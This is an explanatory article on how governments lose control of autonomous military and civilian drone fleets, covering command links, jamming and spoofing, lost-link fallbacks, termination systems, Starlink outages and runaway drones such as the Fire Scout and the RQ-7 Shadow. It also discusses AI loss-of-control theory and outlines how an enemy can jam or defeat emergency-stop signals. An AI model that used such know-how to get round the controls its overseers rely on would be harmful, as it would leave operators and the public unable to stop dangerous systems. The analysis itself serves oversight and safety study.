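# Loss of government control over autonomous military and civilian drone fleets

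## What does it mean for a government to control a drone fleet?

A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that carries no crew. Engineers were steering aircraft by radio during the First World War, and Britain later had a fleet of more than 400 Queen Bees, radio-controlled biplanes that entered service in 1935 as targets for gunnery practice. Armed forces now use drones to scout, carry supplies and attack, while police forces, farmers and delivery firms fly smaller ones. A drone fleet is a large group of these vehicles run as one force or service, with shared software, communication links or command staff.

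There are now too many drones for each to have its own pilot. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. It also reports that on 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems across the US forces. An officer of that rank has formal authority over a fleet, but whether an order reaches the vehicles and changes what they do depends on equipment, some of which belongs to someone else.

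### The parts of a drone system and their owners

An order starts in the human chain of command, which runs from a minister or general down to an operator. The operator enters the task at a control station, which may be a cabin full of screens or a single tablet. Mission software turns the task ("search this valley") into routes and timings and, in a fleet, divides the work among the vehicles. These instructions travel over the command link, the data connection that carries orders to a drone and its status back. The link is a plain radio signal at short range and runs over a network of satellites, mobile-phone masts or relay aircraft at long range.

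A drone carries navigation equipment, an autopilot, an engine, and cameras or weapons. The navigation equipment works out the drone's position from satellite signals and motion sensors. The autopilot compares that position with the planned one and corrects the motors or rudder many times a second. It needs no operator to do this and can hold a course for hours after everyone has lost contact with it, so a drone can be working properly and still be beyond its owner's control.

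A defence ministry usually owns its drones and control stations and employs the commanders and operators, but it is more likely to depend on others for software and satellite navigation. Manufacturers often license the autopilot and mission software to the ministry while keeping the source code and writing the updates. Only a few powers run satellite navigation constellations, and other countries use them on those powers' terms.

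Long-range networks are the clearest case of a government renting what its drones depend on, and even the United States does it. Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026) cites internal Navy documents on a US Navy test in August 2025. A worldwide outage of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California and halted operations for almost an hour. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the reporters that without Starlink the US government would have no access to a global constellation in low orbit. Renting still makes military sense, since an enemy would struggle to disable a network of nearly 10,000 satellites, and the Pentagon's chief information officer said that her department uses several resilient systems. But it also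 leaves the government exposed to the supplier's demands. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported that SpaceX officials argued during the war that the Pentagon should pay more for access.

The vehicles, software and control room of a civilian fleet typically belong to a company, such as a delivery firm, not the state. The government regulates the company through licences and airspace rules.

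### Know, direct, stop

A government controls a fleet when it can tell what the fleet is doing, direct it to do something else, and stop it. Loss of control means the responsible government can no longer do these things, and losing any one of these abilities is a partial loss. Whether the drones work as designed is a separate question.

Suppose an army launches a drone against a fuel depot three hours' flight away. The crew has loaded the route in advance and switched off the command link so that the enemy cannot detect its radio. An hour after launch, the two governments agree a ceasefire. The crew can calculate where the drone should be, but cannot tell whether it has crashed. The government can no longer direct the drone or stop it, even though no part has failed and the drone is following the exact route the crew programmed.

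This is a loss of control even though the army gave up the link knowingly, because it made that decision on the facts at launch, and the test is what it can do now. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's information is still recent when it explodes. Here the gap is three hours. A timer that cut the engine at a set moment would be a fail-safe, a function that puts a drone into a less dangerous state without needing an order. It would limit how long the drone stayed dangerous but would still not let anyone act on the news of the ceasefire.

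In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the loss of control over AI seldom define control. Military authors use the word for a commander's authority over subordinate organisations. Many writers on AI risk use it for the ability to constrain what an AI system does, and some social theorists deny that anyone can control a complex system from outside. Chin and colleagues focus on the person's goals rather than the machine, and count someone as in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and reset goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances arise ("requisite variety" in cybernetics) and lower-level goals that agree with the higher ones.

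A government that cannot reset the goal of the drone on its way to the depot lacks control by both measures. The measures give different results for a fleet that does not respond to orders but reliably wins the battles its government wants won. Chin and colleagues hold that people may keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved, so that government might well count as in control. By the three-part test, however, it has lost control of its fleet. In the opposite case, a fleet responds to every order but is too small to hold the border, so the government controls the fleet but cannot achieve its goal.

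The narrower sense, control over the machines themselves, is the right one for drones because a state has to answer for what its aircraft and weapons do, even when the outcome happens to suit it. The paper's other main point, that control is relative to who has it and at what level, holds in either sense. A platoon may lose control of its drone while the army keeps control of the fleet, and a ministry may lose control of a fleet that its supplier can still switch off.

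### In, on and out of the loop

Armed forces use the image of a loop to describe a person's place in a machine's decisions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines three arrangements (CNAS, 2015). With a human in the loop, the machine takes some action and then waits for a person to approve the next one. With a human on the loop, it carries on without waiting, but a person can step in and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The labels fit single functions better than whole vehicles, because the same drone may steer itself with nobody involved and still need a person's approval to fire.

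The US Defense Department sorts its weapons along these lines. Its categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The "human in the loop" category covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) includes "fire and forget" weapons in it. A person can therefore be in the loop and have very little power. If an officer sends a fire-and-forget drone to hit a fuel depot, the drone counts as having a human in the loop even though nobody can stop it. US policy does not require even this much control. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

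In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for abandoning the idea of humans being in or on the loop. The idea is reassuring, he argues, but it suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That probably goes too far, since a weapon that waits for approval differs from one that does not. But the labels do not indicate whether the person understands the situation and has time to act, which is the concern of the contested standard of meaningful human control.

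Automation means that the software follows fixed rules, while autonomy means that it selects its own way of reaching a goal. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, a note from the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the two by how the drone handles unforeseen events. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set before take-off, and a remote pilot has to take over when something happens that the programme does not cover. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to handle such events without the pilot. A more complex machine does not necessarily leave less for a person to do. A landmine is about as simple as a weapon can be and operates with no human in the loop, whereas a drone with elaborate image recognition may do nothing until someone presses a button.

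Aviation usage muddles the two. *Autonomous Operations Basics* reproduces a definition from the standards body ASTM International, under which an autonomous entity has the ability and authority to determine a new course of action where no plan exists. It also reproduces one from guidance by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, under which an autonomous aircraft does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The drone on its pre-loaded route to the depot is autonomous by ICAO's definition but only automatic by EASA's.

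The term "AI" is even vaguer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues for avoiding it in military debates as far as possible. In weapons alone, it covers software that completes an attack after a drone loses contact with its operator, software that runs an entire engagement, and software that coordinates a swarm, which is a group of drones that one commander directs as a unit. A minister who is told that a fleet "uses AI" therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone can call it back.

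### Why a fleet is harder to control than a drone

Vehicles that share a network, control station or software version can all fail at once for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. The Navy lost the use of all two dozen boats off California until Starlink service returned, whereas a broken engine would have disabled only one.

Some shared faults appear only when many vehicles are running, so a government cannot establish its control over a fleet by testing the drones one at a time. In a Navy test in April 2025, the network struggled with the volume of data. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes the resulting report: "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

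Operators' attention is also in short supply. An operator with one drone can watch it continuously. With thirty, the same operator has two minutes an hour for each, less the time it takes to switch between them and work out what each has been doing. *Enabling the shift from crewed to uncrewed aircraft at scale*, a summary on the conference site DroneTalks, reports that Giuseppe Scannapieco of EASA considers piloting one aircraft remotely simple but thinks the difficulty grows exponentially at 50 to 100. "Exponentially" is surely imprecise, but the two shortages make each other worse, because a shared fault can set off every vehicle's alarms at once in front of the same person.

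### Five routes to losing control

A government can lose a fleet in five ways, and each removes a different part of its control.

- **A broken link.** Hills, a network fault or jamming (noise that drowns a radio signal) can silence the command link. The government then loses its view of the fleet together with the means to direct or stop it, and the vehicles fall back on whatever their designers programmed for that event.
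- **Capture or diversion by an adversary.** An enemy may take over the link, or feed the drones a false satellite-navigation signal, which is called spoofing. This can be worse than silence, since the operator's screen may go on showing a normal flight.
- **Delegation to software.** Commanders hand over a decision on purpose, because people are too few or too slow. They may still see everything the fleet does. They give up the power to direct it for as long as the software acts faster than they can.
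- **Software that misbehaves.** A programming error, a bad update or a badly specified goal makes the fleet do something that nobody ordered. Whether the government can still stop it depends on whether the stop command has to pass through the faulty software.
- **Command by a company or faction.** A supplier or a mutinous unit holds the passwords, the servers or the network. Somebody can still know, direct and stop the fleet, but that somebody is not the government.

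These are hard to tell apart while they are happening. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drone crews began to lose their connections through Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, quotes a soldier whose unit at first blamed the weather. It later emerged that somebody had imposed a speed limit of 160 km/h on the terminals without warning, and that terminals moving faster than this lost the signal. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many missions.

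When the crews lost their link, it looked to their government like someone else's command. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) collects the competing accounts. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits on speed come from the US military and ultimately the president. An anonymous White House source said that the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reported the system working again on 15 October, although the Greek article reports that the restrictions lasted a week. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the cut-off "their decision" but said in the same statement that he hoped it was a technical fault.

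## How does the command link work, and why does it fail?

The two directions of a command link can fail separately. An operator may still be watching a drone that has stopped receiving orders, or steering one whose pictures no longer arrive.

### Five kinds of link

Most small drones use direct radio, in which the control station and the drone transmit to each other without a relay. This is quick and does not depend on an outside company. Its range ends roughly at the horizon, because radio waves at the usual frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. Two boats with antennas 3 m above the water lose contact at about 14 km. A drone flying at 100 m can stay in contact with one of those antennas for nearly 50 km, but it loses the link when it descends behind a hill, which for an attack drone often happens in the last seconds before it strikes.

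A satellite link lets operators control a drone beyond the horizon. Traditional communications satellites orbit at 20,000 to 35,000 km and Starlink's at about 550 km (Combs, 2025, *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems*). An order and its acknowledgement take almost half a second to travel through a satellite at 35,000 km, even at the speed of light, which makes it hard to land an aircraft manually. The same exchange takes less than a hundredth of a second through a satellite at 550 km, and most of the remaining delay comes from ground stations and cables.

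A drone can also connect to a mobile network through a modem like a phone's, or pass its data to another drone that relays it. Drones that relay for one another form a mesh. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes meshes as more resilient. Data can travel around a lost drone if there is another route, but a drone at the end of a single chain has no other route.

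Optical fibre can replace the radio link. The drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable that carries orders and pictures as light, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam or trace. The length of the cable limits the drone's range, the reel adds weight, and the cable can snag or snap. Both sides in Ukraine use fibre for single attack drones, but it suits fleets badly because every vehicle trails its own cable.

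Two teams have tested the radio options on real drones. Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, flew over countryside with a modem on the network of the US operator Verizon and a small Starlink terminal. Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, used a drone mesh, a small private 5G network and a low-orbit satellite link at an Airbus site near Munich. The table compares their readings with typical values for direct radio and fibre. The Munich figures come from ground measurements made before the flights.

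| Link | Range | Round-trip delay | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | To the horizon | A few milliseconds | Live video at short range | Hills and jamming |
| Low-orbit satellite | Almost worldwide | Chintareddy and colleagues: under 50 ms in 95% of readings. Baltaci and colleagues: 150–200 ms | Chintareddy and colleagues: downloads above 25 Mbit/s in 95% of readings. Baltaci and colleagues: about 5 Mbit/s | Needs a clear view of the sky and a working provider |
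| Mobile network | Wherever masts give coverage | Chintareddy and colleagues: under 150 ms in 80% of readings. Baltaci and colleagues: about 30 ms on private 5G | About 5 Mbit/s in both tests | Patchy coverage, and interference at height |
| Relay between drones | One more hop for each relay | Baltaci and colleagues: about 5 ms | Baltaci and colleagues: above 30 Mbit/s | A lost relay can cut off the drones beyond it |
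| Optical fibre | The reel, commonly 10–20 km | Well under 1 ms | Far more than one camera needs | The cable snags or breaks |

The two satellite readings differ at least threefold, although both links ran through low orbit. Baltaci and colleagues attribute their long delay mainly to the route between the satellite and their own network. Their satellite link also took a few minutes to recover after a break, while the mesh and the 5G network took a few seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 3.6 km in three minutes.

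Chintareddy and colleagues found that flying higher made a drone's mobile signal 15 to 20 decibels stronger (roughly 30 to 100 times), because nothing blocked it. But the drone then had so many masts in view that it switched between them three to four times as often. Slightly more than half of these switches shortened the delay, but the worst added 275 milliseconds. The team also tested a Starlink terminal by tilting it on the ground. At 60 degrees from the vertical, facing south, its delay exceeded 800 milliseconds and its capacity fell almost to zero. They therefore mounted it flat on the drone, but it would still tilt whenever the drone banked hard. They compared the two networks directly on only two flights in a rural area, so the result could well be the opposite in a city.

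### Connected but too late

A drone with several links can use them all at once. Baltaci and colleagues sent a steady 10 Mbit/s stream from a drone over mesh, 5G and satellite links simultaneously. Software split the stream among the links and reassembled it in order at the receiving end. When one link dropped out, the others kept the connection open.

The data still arrived unevenly. A piece sent by mesh took a few milliseconds, then waited in a queue until an earlier piece arrived by satellite. The backlog is roughly the stream's rate multiplied by the difference in delay, so at 10 Mbit/s and a difference of 0.17 seconds, about 1.7 million bits are waiting. When the missing piece arrived, the software released everything in a burst, and the delivery rate swung between almost nothing and about 35 Mbit/s. Beyond the mesh's range, neither of the remaining links could carry the stream alone,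 so data piled up on the drone.

Baltaci and colleagues therefore distinguish "connectivity continuity", which means that at least one path is open at every moment, from "service continuity", which means that every piece of data also arrives within a set time. The first does not guarantee the second. An operator whose screen shows a fleet as connected may be looking at where it was a while ago, and an order to stop that shares a queue with video will also be late. Designers can prevent much of this by sending orders ahead of everything else and discarding stale pictures. The team deliberately left out such measures, so their results show the danger of combining links carelessly and probably overstate the delays a well-designed fleet would have.

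### Why distance decides a jamming contest

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency to which a receiver is tuned. Noise and signal both weaken with the square of the distance they travel, because the same power spreads over an ever larger sphere. For a receiver that picks up signals equally from all directions, this gives a simple ratio:

**jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ controller power) × (controller distance ÷ jammer distance)²**

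Suppose an operator's controller transmits at 1 watt from 10 km away, and the enemy has a 10-watt jammer 2 km beyond the drone. The jammer is ten times as powerful and five times as close. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, being five times as close makes the jammer's signal 25 times stronger at the drone. The noise there is therefore 250 times as strong as the operator's signal, or 24 decibels stronger, on a scale where every 10 decibels means a factor of ten. Most of the jammer's advantage comes from its position, and that advantage grows as an attack drone flies towards the enemy.

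Receivers can pick a signal out of stronger noise, so a ratio above one does not always break the link. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, includes a problem about a radio-guided missile whose link works as long as the signal is at least 6% as strong as the jamming, which means it tolerates jamming about 17 times as strong as the signal. A drone with the same tolerance would still stop receiving commands at 250 to 1, and its operator would have to come within about 2.6 km to reach it.

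The effect of jamming depends on the jammer's distance from the receiver, so it differs between the two directions of the link. The ground station, which receives the pictures, is 12 km from the jammer in this example. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt, the ratio there is only about 7 to 1, and the pictures get through. The government can then see what its drone is doing but cannot direct or stop it.

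A stronger transmitter would help, and 15 watts would be enough here, but a stronger signal is easier to trace. *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), the U.S. Army's manual of electronic warfare techniques, identifies an enemy who locates the transmitter and attacks it as the greatest threat to battlefield communications. The manual therefore tells units to start at the lowest power and raise it only until the message gets through. It also recommends putting antennas on the side of a hill instead of the top, which hides the operator from the enemy but may reduce the link's range.

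### Bringing the ratio down

Frequency hopping makes a jammer waste power. The transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a secret sequence. If they use 100 channels and the jammer spreads its 10 watts evenly over all of them, each channel gets a hundredth of the noise, and the ratio in the example falls from 250 to 2.5. The US Army's SINCGARS radio, an example used by the U.S. Air Force Academy, hops 111 times a second. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) describes reactive jammers, which detect a signal and immediately transmit on its frequency. Against SINCGARS, such a jammer has about nine milliseconds to do this before the signal changes channels.

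A related technique, direct-sequence spread spectrum, uses a secret code to spread each message over a wide band. The receiver applies the same code, which restores the message and spreads out the jamming. Both techniques use far more of the radio spectrum than the message requires, so protecting live video takes more spectrum than protecting a short order.

Directional antennas strengthen signals from one direction and weaken those from others. JED attributes most improvement in both communications and jamming to better antennas. In the example, the controller is behind the drone and the jammer is ahead of it, which is ideal for a directional antenna. Once the drone has flown past the jammer, the controller and the jammer are in the same direction, and the antenna can hardly separate their signals.

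Fleets pose a further problem for directional antennas, which typically link one transmitter to one receiver, according to a textbook chapter from Argos Press. With dozens of moving drones, each antenna has to keep finding the right neighbour. *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) models a swarm that estimates the direction of the jamming and steers its beams accordingly. The model assumes that the drones coordinate their beams over a separate slow channel that jamming cannot affect, which is the kind of robust link a fleet under jamming lacks. It also assumes that the drones need no contact with a control station, so even if the design worked as modelled, it would keep them in touch with one another without showing how their government could reach them.

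Relays reduce the jammer's advantage by shortening the distance each signal has to travel. If a second drone with a 1-watt transmitter flies 7 km along the route, its signal travels only 3 km to the far drone, and the jammer-to-signal ratio there falls to about 23. The relay also has to receive orders from the controller, 7 km behind it, with the jammer 5 km ahead, and its own ratio is about 20. The worse hop limits the whole link, but even there the jammer's advantage has fallen more than tenfold. A second relay, suitably placed, brings the ratio on every hop to 10 to 1 or lower, though each relay is another aircraft the enemy can shoot down.

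### Many vehicles on one link

A fleet can overload a link even without enemy interference. If 24 vessels each send back video at 5 Mbit/s, they need 120 Mbit/s in total. If each sends only short status messages at 10 kbit/s, the fleet needs 0.24 Mbit/s, 500 times less. A connection like the satellite link near Munich could carry video from one vessel, or about twenty times the status messages of all 24. Giving every vessel its own terminal helps only up to a point, because nearby terminals share the capacity of the same satellites, much as phones in a stadium share a few masts.

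A government with only a low-bandwidth link can still track its drone fleet and order it home. But it loses the images, which give a person much of what they need to judge whether a target is the right one.

### The US Navy's tests in 2025

The Navy ran into this limit in tests in California, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in April 2026. In the April 2025 trials, which combined uncrewed boats with flying drones, the volume of data strained Starlink. In its safety report, the Navy also found fault with radios made by Silvus and a network system from the satellite company Viasat.

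The Navy's programme uses craft from BlackSea and Saronic that look like speedboats without seats. Further tests followed in the summer, and the Starlink connection was intermittent in the weeks before the August outage, for reasons the documents do not make clear. The outage left the two dozen boats adrift for almost an hour. This was fairly harmless, but that depended on what the boats did after losing the link and on the sea around them being empty enough.

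Accounts of the outage itself differ. Reuters calls it global and says that it affected millions of users, but gives no day. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August 2025 and confines it to parts of North America. The date is very probably right, since Starlink did fail that day, but the extent looks too small. it-daily (2025) reported that complaints began at about 1:56 pm Eastern time and passed 30,000 in the United States alone. Sultanli (2025), in *A problem has occurred with Starlink satellite internet*, gives a total of about 43,000, with some from Britain, Germany and Mexico, and adds that service returned shortly afterwards. UNN's *Not just YouTube* mentions problems in Ukraine from 9 pm local time, about when the US complaints began. All three counts come from Downdetector, a website where users report faults, so they show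 where people complained but cannot confirm or refute Reuters' figure of millions.

A longer outage, on 24 July, had lasted about two and a half hours. In a statement reprinted by TechCentral, Starlink's head of engineering blamed the software that runs the core of the network. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that terminals reconnected gradually and in no regional order, which fits a software failure better than broken hardware. Having many satellites does not protect against a fault in software they all share, so a fleet that relies on Starlink is exposed to a common-cause failure from outside the fleet.

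A satellite network could suffer both of that summer's outages and still meet a 99.9% reliability target, which allows almost nine hours of downtime over a year. Chintareddy and colleagues cite earlier trials that found it hard to reach that level on command links over mobile networks.

The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the boats. Its chief information officer's general assurance about several resilient systems may be true of the department as a whole, but these operators either had no second link to the boats or could not get one working within the hour. The April trials are another reason to doubt the assurance, because they used equipment from three suppliers and each supplier's equipment had problems.

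Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere is worth the risk of an outage during an operation. This is a strong argument for using Starlink, since a boat beyond the horizon may otherwise have a much slower link or none, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. An outage that delays an exercise by an hour could, in a war, come in the middle of an attack. On 15 September 2025 Starlink went down again, during a geomagnetic storm, and Ukraine's drone commander reported that it had failed along the entire front line, according to Notebookcheck (2025). Interruptions can also be deliberate, and heise online mentions reports that Russia has been able to disrupt the service extensively.

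### More links, more ways in

Operators usually guard against a lost link by adding backup links. The U.S. Army requires its staffs to plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and to set the order in which a unit tries them. A drone fleet might try satellite first, then a mobile network, then a relay aircraft, and finally plain radio. This works only if the links fail for different reasons. If two satellite services reach a drone boat through the same modem, a fault in that modem cuts off both.

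An enemy can try to send false orders to any receiver that accepts real ones. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) separates attacks on the connection between drone and command centre from attacks on the coordination between drones. The first group includes eavesdropping, jamming and "man-in-the-middle" attacks, in which an intruder intercepts messages between the two ends and can alter them. A fleet that adds a mesh network between drones to survive the loss of its satellite link is also exposed to the second group. Encryption and authentication, which checks that an order comes from the drone's owner, make intrusion much harder, but every link then needs its own keys and updates, and often another supplier whose staff have access to the equipment.

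Designers can limit the damage by letting a backup link carry only a few orders, such as "return" or "stop". An intruder on that link could not order the fleet to attack but could still stop it, which makes the government's emergency stop an attractive target for an enemy.

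## What does a drone do when it loses its link?

When a drone loses every link, it follows its lost-link procedure, a set of instructions that its operator or manufacturer stored on board. No one can give it new orders until a link returns.

### The timer and the five fallbacks

A control station and a drone exchange short "heartbeat" messages, typically about once a second, to confirm that the link works. Each heartbeat the drone receives resets a timer, and if the timer runs out, the drone's software treats the link as lost. A longer timer prevents trivial gaps in coverage from interrupting a flight, but it also lets the drone fly unsupervised for longer.

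*FAA/Skyward Memorandum of Agreement (MOA) Bimonthly Report* (O'Neill and Dulal, 2022) describes 274 flights that Verizon's drone company Skyward made over the mobile network in Florida, California and Missouri in the winter of 2021–22. All three types of aircraft were set to start their fallback ten seconds after the last heartbeat signal. At the average cruising speed of 14 m/s, a drone covers 140 m in that time. On one flight, though, the fallback started about 25 seconds after the last heartbeat. The slowest message took almost 20 seconds to make the round trip, so a slow link can also count as lost.

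Meanwhile, the modem keeps searching for a mobile mast, and the crew can try another radio. During a flight over Kansas City, the pilot took control through a short-range radio after the fallback had begun, then continued the mission when the mobile connection returned. Links can also fail for reasons other than poor reception. In California, a ground radio shut down because the crew had not checked its battery lights.

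If no link returns in time, the software starts one of five fallbacks.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | A known position and enough energy to wait | In busy airspace, or where the link cannot return |
| Return to the launch point | A known position, enough energy for the journey, and a clear route | Among hills, tall buildings or other aircraft, or when the launch point is a ship that has moved |
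| Land at once | Flat, empty ground below | Over crowds, roads or water |
| Continue the mission | Navigation that works without the link, and orders that still apply | Wherever the situation may have changed since launch |
| Flight termination | A working cut-off and somewhere harmless to fall | Over anything except empty land or sea |

Circling works well when the fault is on the ground. On 14 February 2025, the control cabin for a Tekever AR5, a surveillance drone operating from Lydd airport in southern England, lost power after someone disconnected a laptop, which isolated the backup supply. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reports that the drone flew a holding pattern, visible to air traffic control through its transponder, until the crew set up emergency communications and flew it back. Staying in place fails when the drone's position is what blocks the signal. *Dependability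 of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) describes a drone that loses its signal behind a tall building and hovers there until its battery runs out and it crashes.

Returning against the wind takes more energy than flying the same distance in still air. A drone that cruises at 15 m/s flies out at 20 m/s with a 5 m/s tailwind and comes back at 10 m/s, so the return takes twice as long. The return also depends on satellite navigation and a compass. Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, a Croatian news item, explains that a drone that has lost its navigation data as well as its link drifts with the wind. An enemy who jams both satellite navigation and the command link therefore disables the return too.

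Large drones share the sky with airliners, so air traffic controllers need to know when a drone loses its link. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, suggests telling them within two minutes. It also suggests that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after controllers receive its route. Crews can cancel a fallback that is working. During a night search for a missing person in December 2025, a drone with a low battery turned for home, but the pilot cancelled the return and flew on manually, and the drone had a collision (AAIB, 2026).

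Ground vehicles have an easier fallback because they can brake and stay where they are. A boat can stop its engine but will drift, as two dozen Navy boats did off California. An aircraft has to keep using energy or come down.

### Fences, watchdogs and termination systems

A geofence is a boundary stored in software that a drone is not supposed to cross. The autopilot repeatedly compares the drone's position with the boundary and makes the drone stop, turn back or land when it comes too close. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so designers add a second fence well inside the real limit to trigger these actions early. A geofence can be no more accurate than the drone's estimate of its own position, and the manufacturer can remove it. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, raised safety and security concerns about DJI's removal of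 geofencing from its drones.

A watchdog timer guards against the computer freezing. It is usually a small separate circuit that the main program has to reset every fraction of a second. If the resets stop, the watchdog restarts the computer or switches to a backup. It cannot detect a program that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, because that program still sends the resets.

Flight termination, the last resort, deliberately ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors and opening a parachute, or by locking the control surfaces so that the aircraft spirals down. An independent termination system has its own receiver, its own battery and a few simple circuits in place of the autopilot's software. It needs its own receiver because a stop order can't arrive over the ordinary radio once that radio has failed. It needs its own battery because the main electrical supply can fail while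 a petrol engine keeps running. It bypasses the autopilot because the fault that made the drone dangerous can also block the stop order.

Invented figures illustrate how much it matters that the autopilot and the termination system fail independently. Suppose the autopilot goes badly wrong on one flight in 1,000 and the termination system fails on one in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, both occur on one flight in 100,000. If a shared power fault also disables both systems on one flight in 10,000, the drone becomes unstoppable about eleven times as often, although each system on its own looks almost as reliable as before.

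A termination system can also destroy a healthy aircraft. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the space bar and set off the self-destruct function of a Fire Scout, a US Navy robot helicopter. The blog calls the headlines about this sensationalist, and a second-hand account is weak evidence, but the risk is real for any fleet. If a termination system acted wrongly on one flight in 10,000, a fleet making 10,000 flights a day would lose about one healthy drone a day.

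### Three runaways

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an uncrewed F6F-5K Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a target, from Point Mugu in California. It soon stopped responding to commands and turned towards Los Angeles. The Navy had no suitable fighter, so the Air Force sent two F-89D Scorpions. Their automatic firing system failed because of a design flaw, and they no longer had gun sights, so the crews had to aim by hand. They fired all 208 of their rockets but failed to bring the drone down. It ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale, cutting three power cables on the way.

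The rockets did far more damage, starting fires that burned about 1,000 acres (400 hectares) and took 500 firefighters two days to control. Fragments also tore through houses in Palmdale, although nobody died. The episode, now known as the Battle of Palmdale, showed that shooting at a runaway drone is a poor substitute for an onboard system that can end its flight.

The Fire Scout's runaway flight on 2 August 2010 happened because its lost-link procedure failed. The helicopter lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield at once, but a Navy spokesman said this "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts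 it about 40 miles from the city.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as the lost-link routine was about to begin, and cancelled the routine. The operators regained control by switching to a second ground station after about 20 minutes (CBS News) or 30 minutes (IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times). Meanwhile, the transponder reported the lost link to air traffic control, so the government still knew where its aircraft was. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006 (FlightGlobal, 2010), which was evidently too few to expose a fault that depended on two events happening at almost the same moment.

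On 31 January 2017, US Army soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed surveillance drone, and lost the link almost immediately. The Army searched the area and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated there, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. The drone had actually kept flying, and nine days later a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver, about 630 miles from the launch site.

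Stars and Stripes, the US forces' newspaper, gives the Shadow's range as 77 miles, but that is the reach of its ground radio, and the aircraft can stay up for nine hours. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told the newspaper that the drone's return programming may have failed and that it probably kept to its last heading. The radar track doesn't fit a constant heading well, since the drone flew east and then turned sharply north after entering New Mexico. The Army was still investigating the cause. The government had searched the wrong state because it assumed that the drone had crashed when it went silent.

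### The armed drone's dilemma

Each fallback has an extra risk when the drone is armed. An enemy who follows a returning drone may find the crew that launched it. If a drone lands in hostile territory, the enemy can take its explosives, and possibly its software and encryption keys. A drone that circles is an easy target. One that continues its mission may be following outdated orders, like the drone on its way to the fuel depot after the ceasefire. Wood and colleagues call finishing an attack without a link "last mile targeting", and US policy restricts it for some weapons.

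A predictable fallback also gives the enemy a crude form of control. If jammed drones fly home, anyone with a jammer can turn back an attack. If they carry on, jamming no longer protects the target, but it still prevents the government from recalling them. Commanders in a heavily jammed war have good reason to choose drones that carry on, because that setting makes the fleet hardest to defeat, but it also leaves their own government with the least control.

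Flight termination does not remove the problem, because designers still have to decide what a drone should do when it receives no signal. Some systems end the flight when they receive a coded order, so an enemy can keep the drone flying by jamming that order. Others end the flight when a continuous "keep flying" signal stops. These still work under jamming, but an enemy can bring down the fleet by jamming the signal. Authentication makes either signal much harder to forge, provided that the keys stay secret, but it does not prevent jamming.

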